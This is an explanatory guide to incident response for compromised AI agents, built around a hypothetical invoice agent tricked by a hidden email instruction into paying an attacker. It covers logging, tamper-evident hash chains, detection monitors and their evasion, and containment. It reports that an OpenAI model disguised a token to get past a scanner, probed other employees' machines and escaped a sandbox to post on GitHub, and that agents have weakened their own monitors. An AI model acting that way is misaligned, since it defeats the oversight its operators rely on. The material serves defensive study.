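At the end of the run, the agent might report that it had checked the supplier's details and prepared the payment. The model generates that report, so the hidden instruction that changed the account could also have determined its contents. The model's reasoning has the same weakness. Investigators can use both to help explain why an agent acted, but not to establish what it did.

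The system that received an action provides better evidence of it than the agent's own account. A payment system, for example, writes its own log, which the agent has no permission to edit. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to keep logs out of the agent's reach, since agents have weakened their own monitors before. The harness's log falls between the two in reliability. The model doesn't write it, but an agent that can run commands on the harness's server may be able to change it, so the harness should send each record to another machine immediately.

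A receiving system's log is also incomplete. The payment system's log can show that a particular token requested a payment to the account ending 7731 at 10:42, but not that an email suggested it. If several agents share the token, the log doesn't show which one acted. The simplest remedy is for the harness to send the trace ID with every tool call and for the receiving system to save it. If an outside system has no field for the ID, the team has to match entries by time and content. This is error-prone at more than two calls a second, because a five-second difference between the two clocks spans about a dozen other calls. CoSAI also recommends keeping the web server and database logs of anything the AI system touched.

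Mitiga's co-founder finds the October key practices lacking on these records because they leave out identity. He points to practice 3.2, which by his account names only the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor. The National Law Review's summary gives the same four layers, so he is right about the list.

But the document does deal with identity elsewhere. Practice 1.1 tells operators to limit each agent's access to what its task requires, and NIST, NSA and CISA include credential management as a basic part of preparation. They also tell operators to revoke credentials after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the document refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. The agencies therefore cover limiting an agent's access before an incident and revoking its credentials afterwards, but not monitoring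 how the agent uses those credentials in between. A deployer should add identity as a fifth layer, because it may be the only layer the deployer can see when a vendor hosts the agent.

### Hash chains

An intruder who reaches the log can edit it, and a hash chain makes some edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same value. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

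h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

If an intruder changes the account number in record 3 of a five-record log, a checker that recomputes h_3 gets a value that differs from the stored one. If the intruder replaces h_3 as well, the check fails at record 4, because h_4 was computed from the old h_3. The intruder has to recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5. H is public and needs no secret key, so anyone who can write to the whole file can do this in a moment, and the altered log will pass every check.

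To catch that, somebody else must hold an earlier copy of h_5, which the intruder's new h_5 won't match. The outside copy is also needed if the intruder deletes records 4 and 5, because records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain and nothing in them shows that more records followed. Only someone who kept the number 5 and the value h_5 can tell that the end is missing.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source Python package that builds such a chain inside an agent. Its author, Brian Kuan, proposes that a witness outside the operator's control regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. He intends to fund the project by running one, which is a reason to compare alternatives but doesn't weaken the case for a witness. An operator who alone holds the chain can change a record and recompute the hashes, just as the operator in the article's example can delete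 a day of records. The article therefore overstates the protection when it claims that such a chain proves that nobody altered or reordered a record.

The witness also has to store hashes often. The invoice agent makes about 139 tool calls a minute, so if the witness stores a hash every ten minutes, an intruder can remove up to 1,390 recent records before the next hash without leaving a trace in the chain. Sending a hash every few seconds adds almost no overhead. For the company's own purposes, the witness can be a separate cloud account with different administrators, but a customer or an insurer would have little reason to trust a witness that the company runs itself.

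A hash chain cannot reveal a record that was never written. If an intruder switches logging off for a minute, the next record attaches to the last one that exists, and the chain is still valid. Investigators can find the gap by comparing the agent's log with the receiving system's. If the payment system received 61 requests under the agent's token in an hour and the agent's log has 60, one is missing. A missing record may have an innocent cause, such as a crash, but someone needs to investigate.

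A newer proposal uses hardware to confirm which software produced the record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record links the software that ran, the policies that applied and the tools the agent used, and a third party can verify it. This could expose a modified harness that omits records, but it wouldn't identify the malicious email, because the approved software was running as intended when the agent read it.

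### Storage and retention

Suppose a tool call record takes up 6 KB, including arguments and results, and the full context of a run takes up 100 KB. The invoice agent then produces:

- 200,000 tool calls × 6 KB = 1.2 GB a day
- 20,000 contexts × 100 KB = 2.0 GB a day
- 3.2 GB a day in total, or 288 GB over 90 days

That would fit on an ordinary laptop. The estimate assumes that the harness saves each context once, at the end of the run, which is enough if each step only adds text. If the harness saved the whole context at every step, and the text grew evenly from 10 KB to 100 KB over ten steps, the contexts would take up 11 GB a day instead of 2 GB. But if the harness shortens long contexts during the run, it must save the text before each cut, or the malicious email may be missing from the final version.

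Ninety days is a common retention period, but it may be too short, since some of the labs involved in incidents in 2026 took about three or four months to confirm or disclose them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that the baseline for US federal agencies in CISA's Logging Reference Architecture of August 2026 is that logs should be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. CISA distinguishes searchable logs from those in cheaper storage that a team can still retrieve, and from unalterable copies it may need as evidence. A year of the invoice agent's records would come to about 1.2 TB.

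CISA also warns against keeping the only permanent copy of logs in a SIEM, the platform security teams use to collect and search them. A SIEM becomes expensive as log volume grows, and it may lose detail when it processes incoming records. Agent logs are especially vulnerable because a platform that shortens long fields could cut off the hidden instruction at the bottom of an email. The original logs should go into storage that nobody can alter, with a copy in the SIEM for searching.

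### Privacy and secrets

Cost is therefore a weak reason for keeping less. Privacy is a stronger one, since a year of the invoice agent's contexts would hold most of the company's correspondence with its suppliers. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. A vague hope that the data might one day help an investigation is a poor justification for keeping it. The National Law Review advises legal and compliance staff to reconcile the October practices with privacy duties and existing retention schedules before an incident. Microsoft also tells teams to reconcile logging defaults designed for privacy with the needs of incident response.

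Prompts can also contain passwords and access keys, because people paste them into messages and tools return them in results. Anyone who steals the log gets those credentials too. The harness can remove secrets before it writes a record, but it usually has to recognise them by their format, so it will miss a password in an ordinary sentence. A filter that is too broad will also remove details the investigation needs, such as a bank account number.

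Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary instead of the raw arguments, Help Net Security reports. This protects suppliers, but the responder can no longer read the false account number and can only use the hash to confirm a number they already suspect. An ordinary hash is also weak protection for short values, since a computer can try all 100 million eight-digit account numbers within minutes. A keyed hash is safer if the key is stored separately from the log.

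The best compromise for the invoice agent is probably to keep two stores. One holds the tool call records for a year, with secrets removed but supplier and account numbers intact. The other holds the contexts for 90 days under encryption, and only named responders can open them, after recording a reason. Together the stores need about 618 GB, roughly half the space needed to keep everything for a year. When the team declares an incident, it suspends deletion for the affected runs. A company whose contracts don't guarantee early warning from its vendors might keep the contexts for longer, but it should be able to explain why.

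Deleting a context would break a hash chain computed over its full text. If the chain instead includes only a keyed hash of each context, the company can delete the context when the 90 days are up and leave the chain intact. Its lawyers would need to decide whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data.

The log also needs better protection than most databases get. CISA calls logging infrastructure "a security-critical capability" because an attacker who compromises it can prevent detection and corrupt evidence. An agent log is also a risk to any AI tool that reads it, since a malicious email stored there can still work as a prompt injection. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used for forensic analysis, so a tool that reads the logged contexts should run in isolation, without access to anything it could damage.

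### What official guidance still lacks

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) describes how much of this remains unsettled. The report, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An incident response team mainly needs the security category, but the others can provide clues. For instance, a rise in complaints from unpaid suppliers would probably first appear as a functionality fault.

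Rao and colleagues identify problems including logging across distributed infrastructure, detecting drift and identifying deceptive behaviour. They also found that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. How often to monitor and how far to rely on automated checks are still open questions. Rao and colleagues report what experts and the literature regard as difficult, but don't test any solutions. Logging is hard for the invoice agent because the evidence for one payment is spread over the harness, the mailbox, the supplier database, the payment system and the model provider, each with its own clock and retention period.

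The existing guidance on logs is old. NIST published its guide to log management, SP 800-92, in September 2006 and a draft revision in October 2023. According to NIST's *Log Management* page, the agency is still working through comments on the draft, which covers only planning and excludes the technology for managing logs and the use of the data in them. Even a finished revision would not tell a company which fields an agent's record needs.

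NIST's November 2026 plans could fill some of that gap. The agency may update SP 800-92 or publish more resources on model life cycle events, telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until then, CISA's architecture is the most practical official document, because its appendices include a checklist for whether logs work. A log source can be fully connected and still fail that check if its data arrives late or has unreliable timestamps. The company could test the invoice agent's logs by picking one payment from last month and timing how long it takes to find the email behind it.

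## Detecting a compromised agent

The invoice agent's log contains everything needed to spot the false bank account, but at 200,000 tool calls a day nobody will find it by reading the log. Companies therefore rely on monitors, which are rules, statistical models or language models that check agent activity and raise alerts. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten thought they could root out a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes. Both figures are self-assessments, and published tests of detectors give less reason for confidence.

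### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares one event in the log with a list or limit set in advance, so a responder can see exactly why it did or didn't fire. Rules for agents usually cover which tools an agent may call, where it may send money or data, and how much data it may read. A sample rule from SC Media fires if an agent's credential appears in an unexpected environment, if the agent calls a tool outside its task, or if it exceeds its limit on calls to other systems.

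SC Media acknowledges that most organisations lack an agent registry detailed enough to support such rules, and suggests starting with a manual list of the agents whose mistakes would do the most damage. It adds that narrow rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones produce too many alerts about unusual but legitimate work.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline measures how far an agent identity's activity today departs from its past activity. SC Media's sample rule fires when an agent's output exceeds its historical average by more than three standard deviations. If the activity follows a bell curve, that happens by chance about 0.135% of the time. Checking a daily total would then produce about one false alarm every two years, while checking each of the invoice agent's 20,000 daily runs would produce about 27 a day.

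The baseline can also cover the order of events. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that learns the usual sequence of an agent's tool calls, then flags runs that break the sequence or whose steps don't make sense together. For vendor-hosted agents, Mitiga's co-founder recommends in TechRadar that customers build a baseline for each agent identity in the systems where the agent acts.

A baseline misses attacks that follow the normal pattern, and such attacks on agents are common. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looked for an agent recalling something from memory and then sending a message. The researchers ran it on harmless sessions in which agents recalled a deadline or a contact and emailed their team. It flagged every session in which the recall came before the email. These sessions had the same sequence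 of operations as the attacks and differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector did not examine.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much better detectors perform when they can read the content of tool calls and responses. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only tool names, response lengths and a coarse fingerprint of the arguments scored about 0.64, while those that used the text of the arguments and responses scored above 0.89. A monitor for the invoice agent therefore has to look at the account number as well as whether a payment took place.

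### Three rules and a baseline for the invoice agent

Suppose the company writes one rule each for tools, destinations and data scope, plus one baseline. On a normal day the agent saves new account numbers for an average of 38 suppliers, with a standard deviation of six, so the baseline's limit is 38 + 3 × 6 = 56. The malicious email arrives on 3 November, and in a run on 4 November the agent pays the attacker using the account number saved in its memory.

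| Monitor | Fires if | 3 November | 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rule | The agent calls a tool that is not in its inventory entry | Silent | Silent |
| Destination rule | The account in a payment request differs from the one in the supplier database | Fires at 10:42:04 | Fires when the run prepares the payment |
| Scope rule | One run reads the records of more than three suppliers | Silent | Silent |
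| Baseline | The agent saves more than 56 new account numbers in a day | Silent, at 39 | Silent |

The destination rule fires when the agent prepares a payment to the account ending 7731 while the database still lists the one ending 0294. The alert comes three seconds before the agent saves the false number to memory, while the payment is still in the queue.

The rule checks the supplier database because purchasing staff maintain it and the agent can only read it. A rule that checked the agent's memory would fire on the first day but let the next day's payment through, because by then the memory would hold the false number.

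The destination rule has weaknesses too. It fires falsely for every supplier that has changed banks, until someone updates the database. It doesn't fire if the attacker first persuades purchasing staff to change the record. The baseline would help only in a larger attack. If the attacker had 30 suppliers' accounts changed in one morning, the day's total would pass 56 in the afternoon, after many of the payments were ready to send.

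### Canaries

A canary is a fake credential, file or address that no legitimate task uses, so any use of it should raise an alarm. The company could add a fictitious supplier to the database and leave a fake payment system password in an old email. A run that tries the password, or prepares a payment to the fictitious supplier, is acting outside its task. Retrieving the fake record should not trigger the alarm, because an ordinary search or a backup job can do that harmlessly.

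The October key practices suggest canaries for detecting agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends similar traps against attackers' automated hacking tools. The centre expects these tools to trigger the traps because they currently favour speed over stealth. That reasoning applies best to an agent that explores. An agent that follows a planted instruction may go directly to the record named in it, as the invoice agent did, and never touch a canary. Canaries therefore produce very few false alarms, but an untriggered canary is weak evidence that an agent is acting as intended.

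### Classifiers for injected instructions

An injection classifier is a small model that reads text, usually a tool result, before the agent does. It scores the text, and the harness blocks or reports anything above a chosen threshold. The classifier would give the earliest warning on 3 November, because it checks the hidden sentence before the agent has done anything. It has nothing to detect on 4 November, since the second run reads only a note containing an account number.

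*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the best comparison so far, tested fifteen classifiers on the tool results that agents read. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attack text in the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as injected. For each classifier, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless results raised an alarm, then measured the share of injections caught.

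The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of prompt injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. The larger version of Meta's widely used Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks planted in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo.

Liu attributes the difference to the form of the training data. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, whereas Horizon-Labs was trained on text that resembles what agents read. Training on the attacks themselves didn't help PIGuard. In τ-bench results, it caught 52.1% of attacks that had appeared in its training data as short prompts and 55.8% of attacks that had not appeared there at all.

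False alarms can stop an agent from working. At its default threshold, the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results, enough to block 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update.

Detectors perform worse in tests when attackers adapt to them, so Liu treats all these detection rates as upper limits. Liu also set each threshold using the same harmless results used for the test, which a company can't do in advance.

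It remains unclear which classifier the invoice agent should use. The agent reads email from outside the company, and Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark that includes email. Liu advises testing classifiers on the agent's own tool results. The company could run several on last month's mailbox, with and without planted instructions, and would learn more from that than from any published ranking.

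### Monitors that read whole trajectories

A trajectory monitor reads the ordered record of a run and judges whether the agent is still doing its task. It can be a prompted general language model, often called a judge, or a smaller model built for the purpose. It outputs a verdict or a score, and sometimes identifies the step that looks wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checks on single actions were not enough for a model that worked on its own for long periods. During internal use, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model, so the model disguised the token and got through. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model wrote in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole sequence had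 a good chance of catching it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

The account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model did not necessarily repeat its original actions in the replays. The severity judgement is also debatable. In one of the "low-severity" misses, a model explored other live machines without good reason and tried to get into some belonging to other employees, which many security teams would want to know about immediately.

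A judge's performance depends heavily on its prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested four prompts for the same kind of judge on 10,054 inputs. The lowest detection rate for injections hidden in outside content was 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, and the highest was 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggle to distinguish faulty trajectories from normal ones. It argues for training models to find the faulty step, so that an agent can go back to that step instead of starting over.

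Purpose-built monitors are faster. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small model on 5,752 normal trajectories to score how well the steps fit the task and each other. On a test set of normal trajectories and altered copies, the model caught 91% of the altered copies, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it falsely flagged about 5% of normal trajectories, which would be 1,000 runs a day for the invoice agent.

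The alterations were also fairly obvious, such as closing a music app partway through a search for music. Changing a supplier's bank account is a normal part of the invoice agent's work, so a malicious change would be harder to spot. Accuracy fell on longer runs.

The table sets out the main measurements. Zavrak's detector has no single detection rate because AUROC covers all thresholds at once.

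| Detector and test | Harmless and attacked or faulty cases | Detection | False alarms | When it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs classifier on AgentDojo (Liu) | 585 and 432 tool results | 82.2% | 1% | Before the agent reads the text |
| Horizon-Labs classifier on τ-bench (Liu) | 1,533 and 584 tool results | 100% | 1% | Before the agent reads the text |
| PIGuard classifier on AgentDojo (Liu) | 585 and 432 tool results | 2.1% | 1% | Before the agent reads the text |
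| Trajectory Guard on altered trajectories (Advani) | 1,000 and 836 trajectories | 91% | About 5%, calculated from its precision | 32 milliseconds per trajectory |
| Trajectory Guard on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark (Advani) | None and 3,802 trajectories | 86% | Not measurable without normal cases | 32 milliseconds per trajectory |
| Best content-based detector on RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | 605 and 3,797 sessions, with a fifth of the tasks held back for testing | AUROC 0.975 | Depends on the threshold | After the session ends |

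Zavrak shows that such tests can easily overstate a detector's performance. The detector that had no access to content scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, but 0.640 on new tasks, because it had largely learned to recognise the tasks. The remaining figures may have a similar problem. Eight models produced the harmless sessions and only one was the target of the attacks, so a detector could raise its score by recognising that model's typical behaviour. Zavrak also cites an earlier detector, built on OpenTelemetry traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity.

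Advani considers language-model judges too slow for live use because they took between 557 and 892 milliseconds per trajectory. That delay matters for an agent whose actions take effect immediately. The invoice agent's payments wait in a queue, so even a judge that takes a minute would be fast enough. Zavrak's detector, which waits until the run ends, would also be acceptable for the invoice agent, but it would act too late to stop an agent from sending confidential files.

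On 3 November, a good judge could detect that the new account number came from an outside email and that the agent marked it "confirmed" without any confirmation. On 4 November, the trajectory would show an agent looking up a confirmed account and paying it. To find the fault, the judge would also need the trajectory of the run that wrote the note. The log of memory changes makes it possible to find that run.

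Patrick Oathout, who leads red teaming at Scale AI, told IT Brew that his team looks for reasoning in which an agent acknowledges a restriction and then finds a way around it. But monitors that depend on written reasoning may become less useful. In the same article, the head of the monitoring company Coralogix says reasoning is already becoming harder to decipher.

### Reports from users and outsiders

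People notice things that no monitor covers. CoSAI tells organisations to accept reports from staff, complaints from users and alerts from vendors, and to sort them by severity, the number of systems affected, legal exposure and harm to customers. A report is usually one person's account of one odd event, and someone has to recognise that an agent was involved and connect the account to a run.

The delay can be long. If the supplier's invoice was due in 30 days, the supplier may not complain until December, after the money is gone. According to TechRadar, a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. The company can shorten the delay by training staff who handle payment complaints to ask whether the agent processed the invoice, and by giving them a direct way to reach the security team. A supplier's complaint about a missing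 payment is also strong evidence, because suppliers rarely report a payment missing when they have received it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose two of the invoice agent's 20,000 daily runs are malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of malicious runs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- True alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- False alerts: 19,998 × 0.01 = about 200
- Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ 201.8 = 0.9%

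At five minutes each, checking these alerts takes nearly 17 hours of work a day. Only about one in 112 alerts would be real, so reviewers would probably start closing them unread. The monitor is good by the standards of the published tests, but malicious runs are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless runs produces far more false alerts than real ones.

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would produce two false alerts a day alongside the 1.8 true ones, so about 47% of alerts would be real. Raising detection from 90% to 100% at the old false-alarm rate would leave the share of real alerts at about 1%.

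Liu's 1% false-alarm rate is for each tool result, not each run. If the invoice agent reads ten results in a run and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of harmless runs will raise at least one alarm, which is about 1,900 runs a day. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by applying the classifier only to text that outsiders can write, which here means the emails.

Few published tests are large enough to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. *PVDetector* (2026), which presents a detector for agents with one narrow purpose, uses 100 harmless requests to set its threshold so that at most 1% raise an alarm. A company would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.01%. The invoice agent completes that many in a day and a half, so its owner can measure a rate this low.

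#### Combining signals

Before any alert, the odds that a given run is malicious are about 1 to 10,000. The monitor catches 90% of malicious runs and flags 1% of benign ones, so an alert multiplies those odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. That makes them 90 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.9%. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also fires, the odds rise to 8,100 to 10,000, a probability of about 45%. But if the company acts only when both monitors fire, it catches 81% of malicious runs instead of 90%.

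In practice, signals are rarely independent. A genuine email about a new bank account reads like an instruction, so it may trigger the injection classifier, and it certainly triggers the destination rule. Suppose one in ten of the 200 harmless runs that trip the first monitor also trip the second. That leaves 20 false alerts a day and 1.6 true ones, so about 7% of alerts are real. The best second signal fails for different reasons than the first. Examples are a canary or a login from an unfamiliar server.

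#### Grading alerts

The company can also concentrate on runs that could do serious damage. That day, the agent prepares payments to new account numbers for 40 suppliers. Of these changes, 38 are genuine and two come from the malicious runs. The destination rule flags all 40, including both attacks, so 5% of its alerts are real, more than five times the share for the general monitor. A clerk could phone all 40 suppliers, using the numbers already in the database, in less than a working day.

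The clerk can then use the injection classifier to choose which suppliers to call first. If it catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 20% of the genuine bank changes, it will flag about nine of the 40 runs, and roughly a fifth of those will be real attacks. The remaining calls can wait until later in the day, provided those suppliers' payments are held until the calls are made.

Canary alarms and destination alerts on payments about to leave the queue should wake someone at any hour. An injection alert on a run that changed nothing can go into a daily review. Some of those alerts will be real attacks that failed, and the team should search for other runs that read the same text. This grading works only for harm the company has anticipated. An email that made the agent forward supplier contracts would not trip the destination rule, so the company needs a similar rule for data leaving the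 mailbox.

### Key practices 3 and 4

Practices 3 and 4 of the October guidance cover detection. Practice 3, on monitoring for unexpected activity, starts with defining each agent's security boundary and scope of action. NIST, NSA and CISA separately ask operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. It makes sense to write the scope once and use it for both monitoring and instructions. For example, "Prepare payments only to accounts in the supplier database" can instruct the invoice agent and also serve as the destination rule, a check that doesn't depend on the agent obeying it.

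The practice then calls for real-time monitoring of the model, harness, host and network, with automated checks, according to National Law Review's summary. Different incidents appear at different layers. The invoice agent's payment is visible in the harness but looks normal on the host and the network. OpenAI describes an incident that was more visible on the host and network. Its model was told to post the results of a programming contest only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Host monitoring had an hour to detect the attempts, and a network monitor could have flagged the connection to GitHub.

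Practice 4 is to protect the monitors. Agents must not be able to reach or interfere with monitoring and logs. Operators should have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find their weaknesses, and should assume that any text a monitor reads may contain an attack on it.

For the invoice agent, that text includes the malicious email. The company can isolate the monitor, as it would any AI tool that reads the logs, and also accept only a few fixed answers from it. A successful injection could then cause only a wrong verdict. The destination rule is a useful backup because it only compares two account numbers, so the wording of an email can't change the result.

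Testing also has to cover failures of the monitor. A crashed monitor raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day with nothing to report. The company could send a harmless test invoice with a mismatched account number through the agent every morning, and investigate if the alert doesn't arrive within a few minutes.

### Existing security tools or a separate console

Vendors now sell platforms for monitoring agents. JetStream Security's platform compares each agent's reasoning and messages with its approved purpose to catch, for example, a flight-booking agent that tries to order computers. According to SC Media, the standard rules in conventional security tools check for volume, speed and known attack patterns, and miss an agent that gradually departs from its task.

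SC Media argues against a separate system for monitoring agents, which it expects to become "a second console nobody watches". Analysts already work in the existing security tools, which hold login records, data from individual machines and baselines for human accounts. SC Media recommends sending those tools structured records of tool calls, delegation events and agent identities, and choosing an agent platform partly on whether it can export them.

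This is the better arrangement for most companies, mainly because analysts can combine signals. If the destination rule fires and, in the same minute, the agent's payment token appears on a server that has never used it, the two signals together point to a stolen credential. An analyst who saw only one of them could easily dismiss it. A company can still run a specialised trajectory monitor, as long as its alerts arrive in the same queue as all the others. The queue needs only the alert and the trace ID, so the emails can stay in the restricted store.

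Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding whether to take a production system offline can still take an hour. An alert should therefore give the person on call what they need to decide: the run, the supplier, both account numbers, whether the payment has left the queue, and the name of the person authorized to stop the agent.

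## Containing a compromised agent

The person who receives an alert about the invoice agent usually has to decide what to switch off before anyone knows why the agent acted. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop doubted that isolating one machine would be enough, so they recommended basing containment on an agent's authorisation and access permissions.

### Why isolating one machine may not stop an agent

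Disconnecting the server that runs the invoice agent's harness leaves the agent's tokens valid, its submitted payments in the queue and the false account number in its memory. A new copy of the agent may also be working within a minute, because many companies run important software under a supervisor, a program that starts a new copy elsewhere when the old one stops responding.

Disconnecting the server does not stop a thief who is using a copy of the payment token. The problem grows with the size of the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off at a single point. Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need.

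Telling the agent to stop is not reliable either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, argues that a stop instruction does little if the agent can keep using its tools. The model receives the instruction as text, just as it received the malicious email. The harness and the receiving systems have to enforce the stop, because they can refuse a tool call whatever the model writes.

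### Containment actions from narrow to broad

The table lists nine actions, roughly in order of how much they disrupt, with their costs for the invoice agent.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | The next tool call in that run | Other runs; requests that other systems have accepted | One invoice waits |
| Require approval | Chosen actions, until a person agrees | Everything that needs no approval | About 40 phone calls a day if only payments to changed accounts need approval |
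| Make tools read-only | New payments and changes to records | Reading, and leaks by any remaining route | No new payments; the agent can still match invoices to suppliers |
| Remove a tool | One kind of action | Other tools that could have the same effect | Small for the memory tool, large for the payment tool |
| Revoke credentials | Access under the agent's identity, once the receiving service enforces the revocation | Accepted requests; any credential the team missed | Everything else that uses the same credential fails |
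| Cut outbound network access | Leaks and attacks on outside systems from the agent's own servers | Damage inside the network; stolen tokens in use elsewhere | The agent stops if the block includes the model provider |
| Freeze memory and shared stores | New false entries and, if the team also blocks reading, the use of old ones | Runs that have already read a false entry | Slower runs; other agents that need the store may fail |
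| Stop sub-agents and similar agents | Delegated work, and the same attack on other agents | Scheduled jobs | Every process those agents serve |
| Shut the service down | All new runs | Queued payments, valid tokens, scheduled jobs and altered records | About 830 invoices an hour pile up |

A team doesn't have to take these actions in order. If an agent is sending files to an unknown address, the team should cut its network access first. Shutting down the service is the broadest action, but it still leaves a lot running, so a team that stops there may lose the money in the payment queue.

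Pausing a run is most useful for agents that work for hours. If the invoice agent makes a call every three seconds, a run of ten calls takes half a minute, and only software could pause it in time.

Human approval is practical only for a small share of actions. If each run prepares one payment and a clerk needs a minute to check it, approving all 20,000 payments a day would take 333 hours. The clerk also needs to see the account number in the payment request next to the one in the supplier database, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the attacker's claim that the supplier had confirmed the change.

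An agent limited to read-only tools can't change records, but it can still leak secrets. The EchoLeak attack only needed Copilot to read internal documents and write an image address. Removing a tool can also prompt an agent to look for another route, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised a token to get past a scanner. Someone should therefore watch the agent's calls after a tool is removed.

A network block is easier to apply if the company has prepared for it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit agents to an allowlist of addresses where possible and to send all necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The team can then leave the connection to the model provider open and close the rest. But an attacker can still send data through a permitted address, as the Antigravity demonstration showed.

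Freezing an agent's memory can mean blocking writes or blocking reads. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor's blog post, recommends making the vector store read-only. A vector store is a database that finds text by similarity of meaning, and many agents use one as memory. Making it read-only preserves the evidence and prevents new false entries, but the agent can still read the old ones on its next run. The invoice agent, for example, could still read the false account number the next day. The team therefore also has to block reads, at least of the suspect entries.

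The team has to decide which other agents to stop. Agents that share a memory or a mailbox with the compromised one come first, because they may have read the same text. If the cause might be a harness update or a new model version, the team has to include every agent that uses it. A registry of authorised agents can make stopping them faster. Joint guidance from five countries' cyber agencies recommends that services deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry, according to the news site TechInformed. If every service checks the registry, deleting an agent's entry shuts it out of all of them.

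How much disruption stopping an agent causes also depends on who can do its work in the meantime. NHI Management Group, which runs training on non-human identities, suggests deciding separately how to contain the agent and how to keep the service running, though it notes that no universal standard exists. At the invoice company, the head of accounts payable could choose which invoices clerks should process by hand while the incident commander deals with the agent.

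### Revoking credentials

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder warns that killing an agent's process is not enough if its tokens remain valid. Kovrr says that revoking tokens and the other standard containment steps take minutes, and that classifying the incident and finding out what the agent did are harder. That is plausible for a company that knows what each credential gives access to, but many companies don't. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). The figure is not specific to agents, but an agent's owner faces the same fear that revoking a credential will break something they didn't know depended on it.

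#### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Many services use OAuth, in which the harness attaches an access token to every request it sends to, say, the payment system. Access tokens often expire within about an hour. The harness then gets a new one by sending the authorisation server a refresh token, which may last for weeks or months. Some agents have no refresh token and instead log in to the authorisation server with an ID and a secret, so the team has to disable the secret.

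Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token may keep working. Many access tokens are signed and include their own expiry time. If the payment system checks only the signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorisation server, it will accept the revoked agent's token until it expires.

Suppose the authorisation server issues a new access token just before the team revokes the refresh token, and the agent makes one call every three seconds. The number of further actions depends on the lifetime of the access token:

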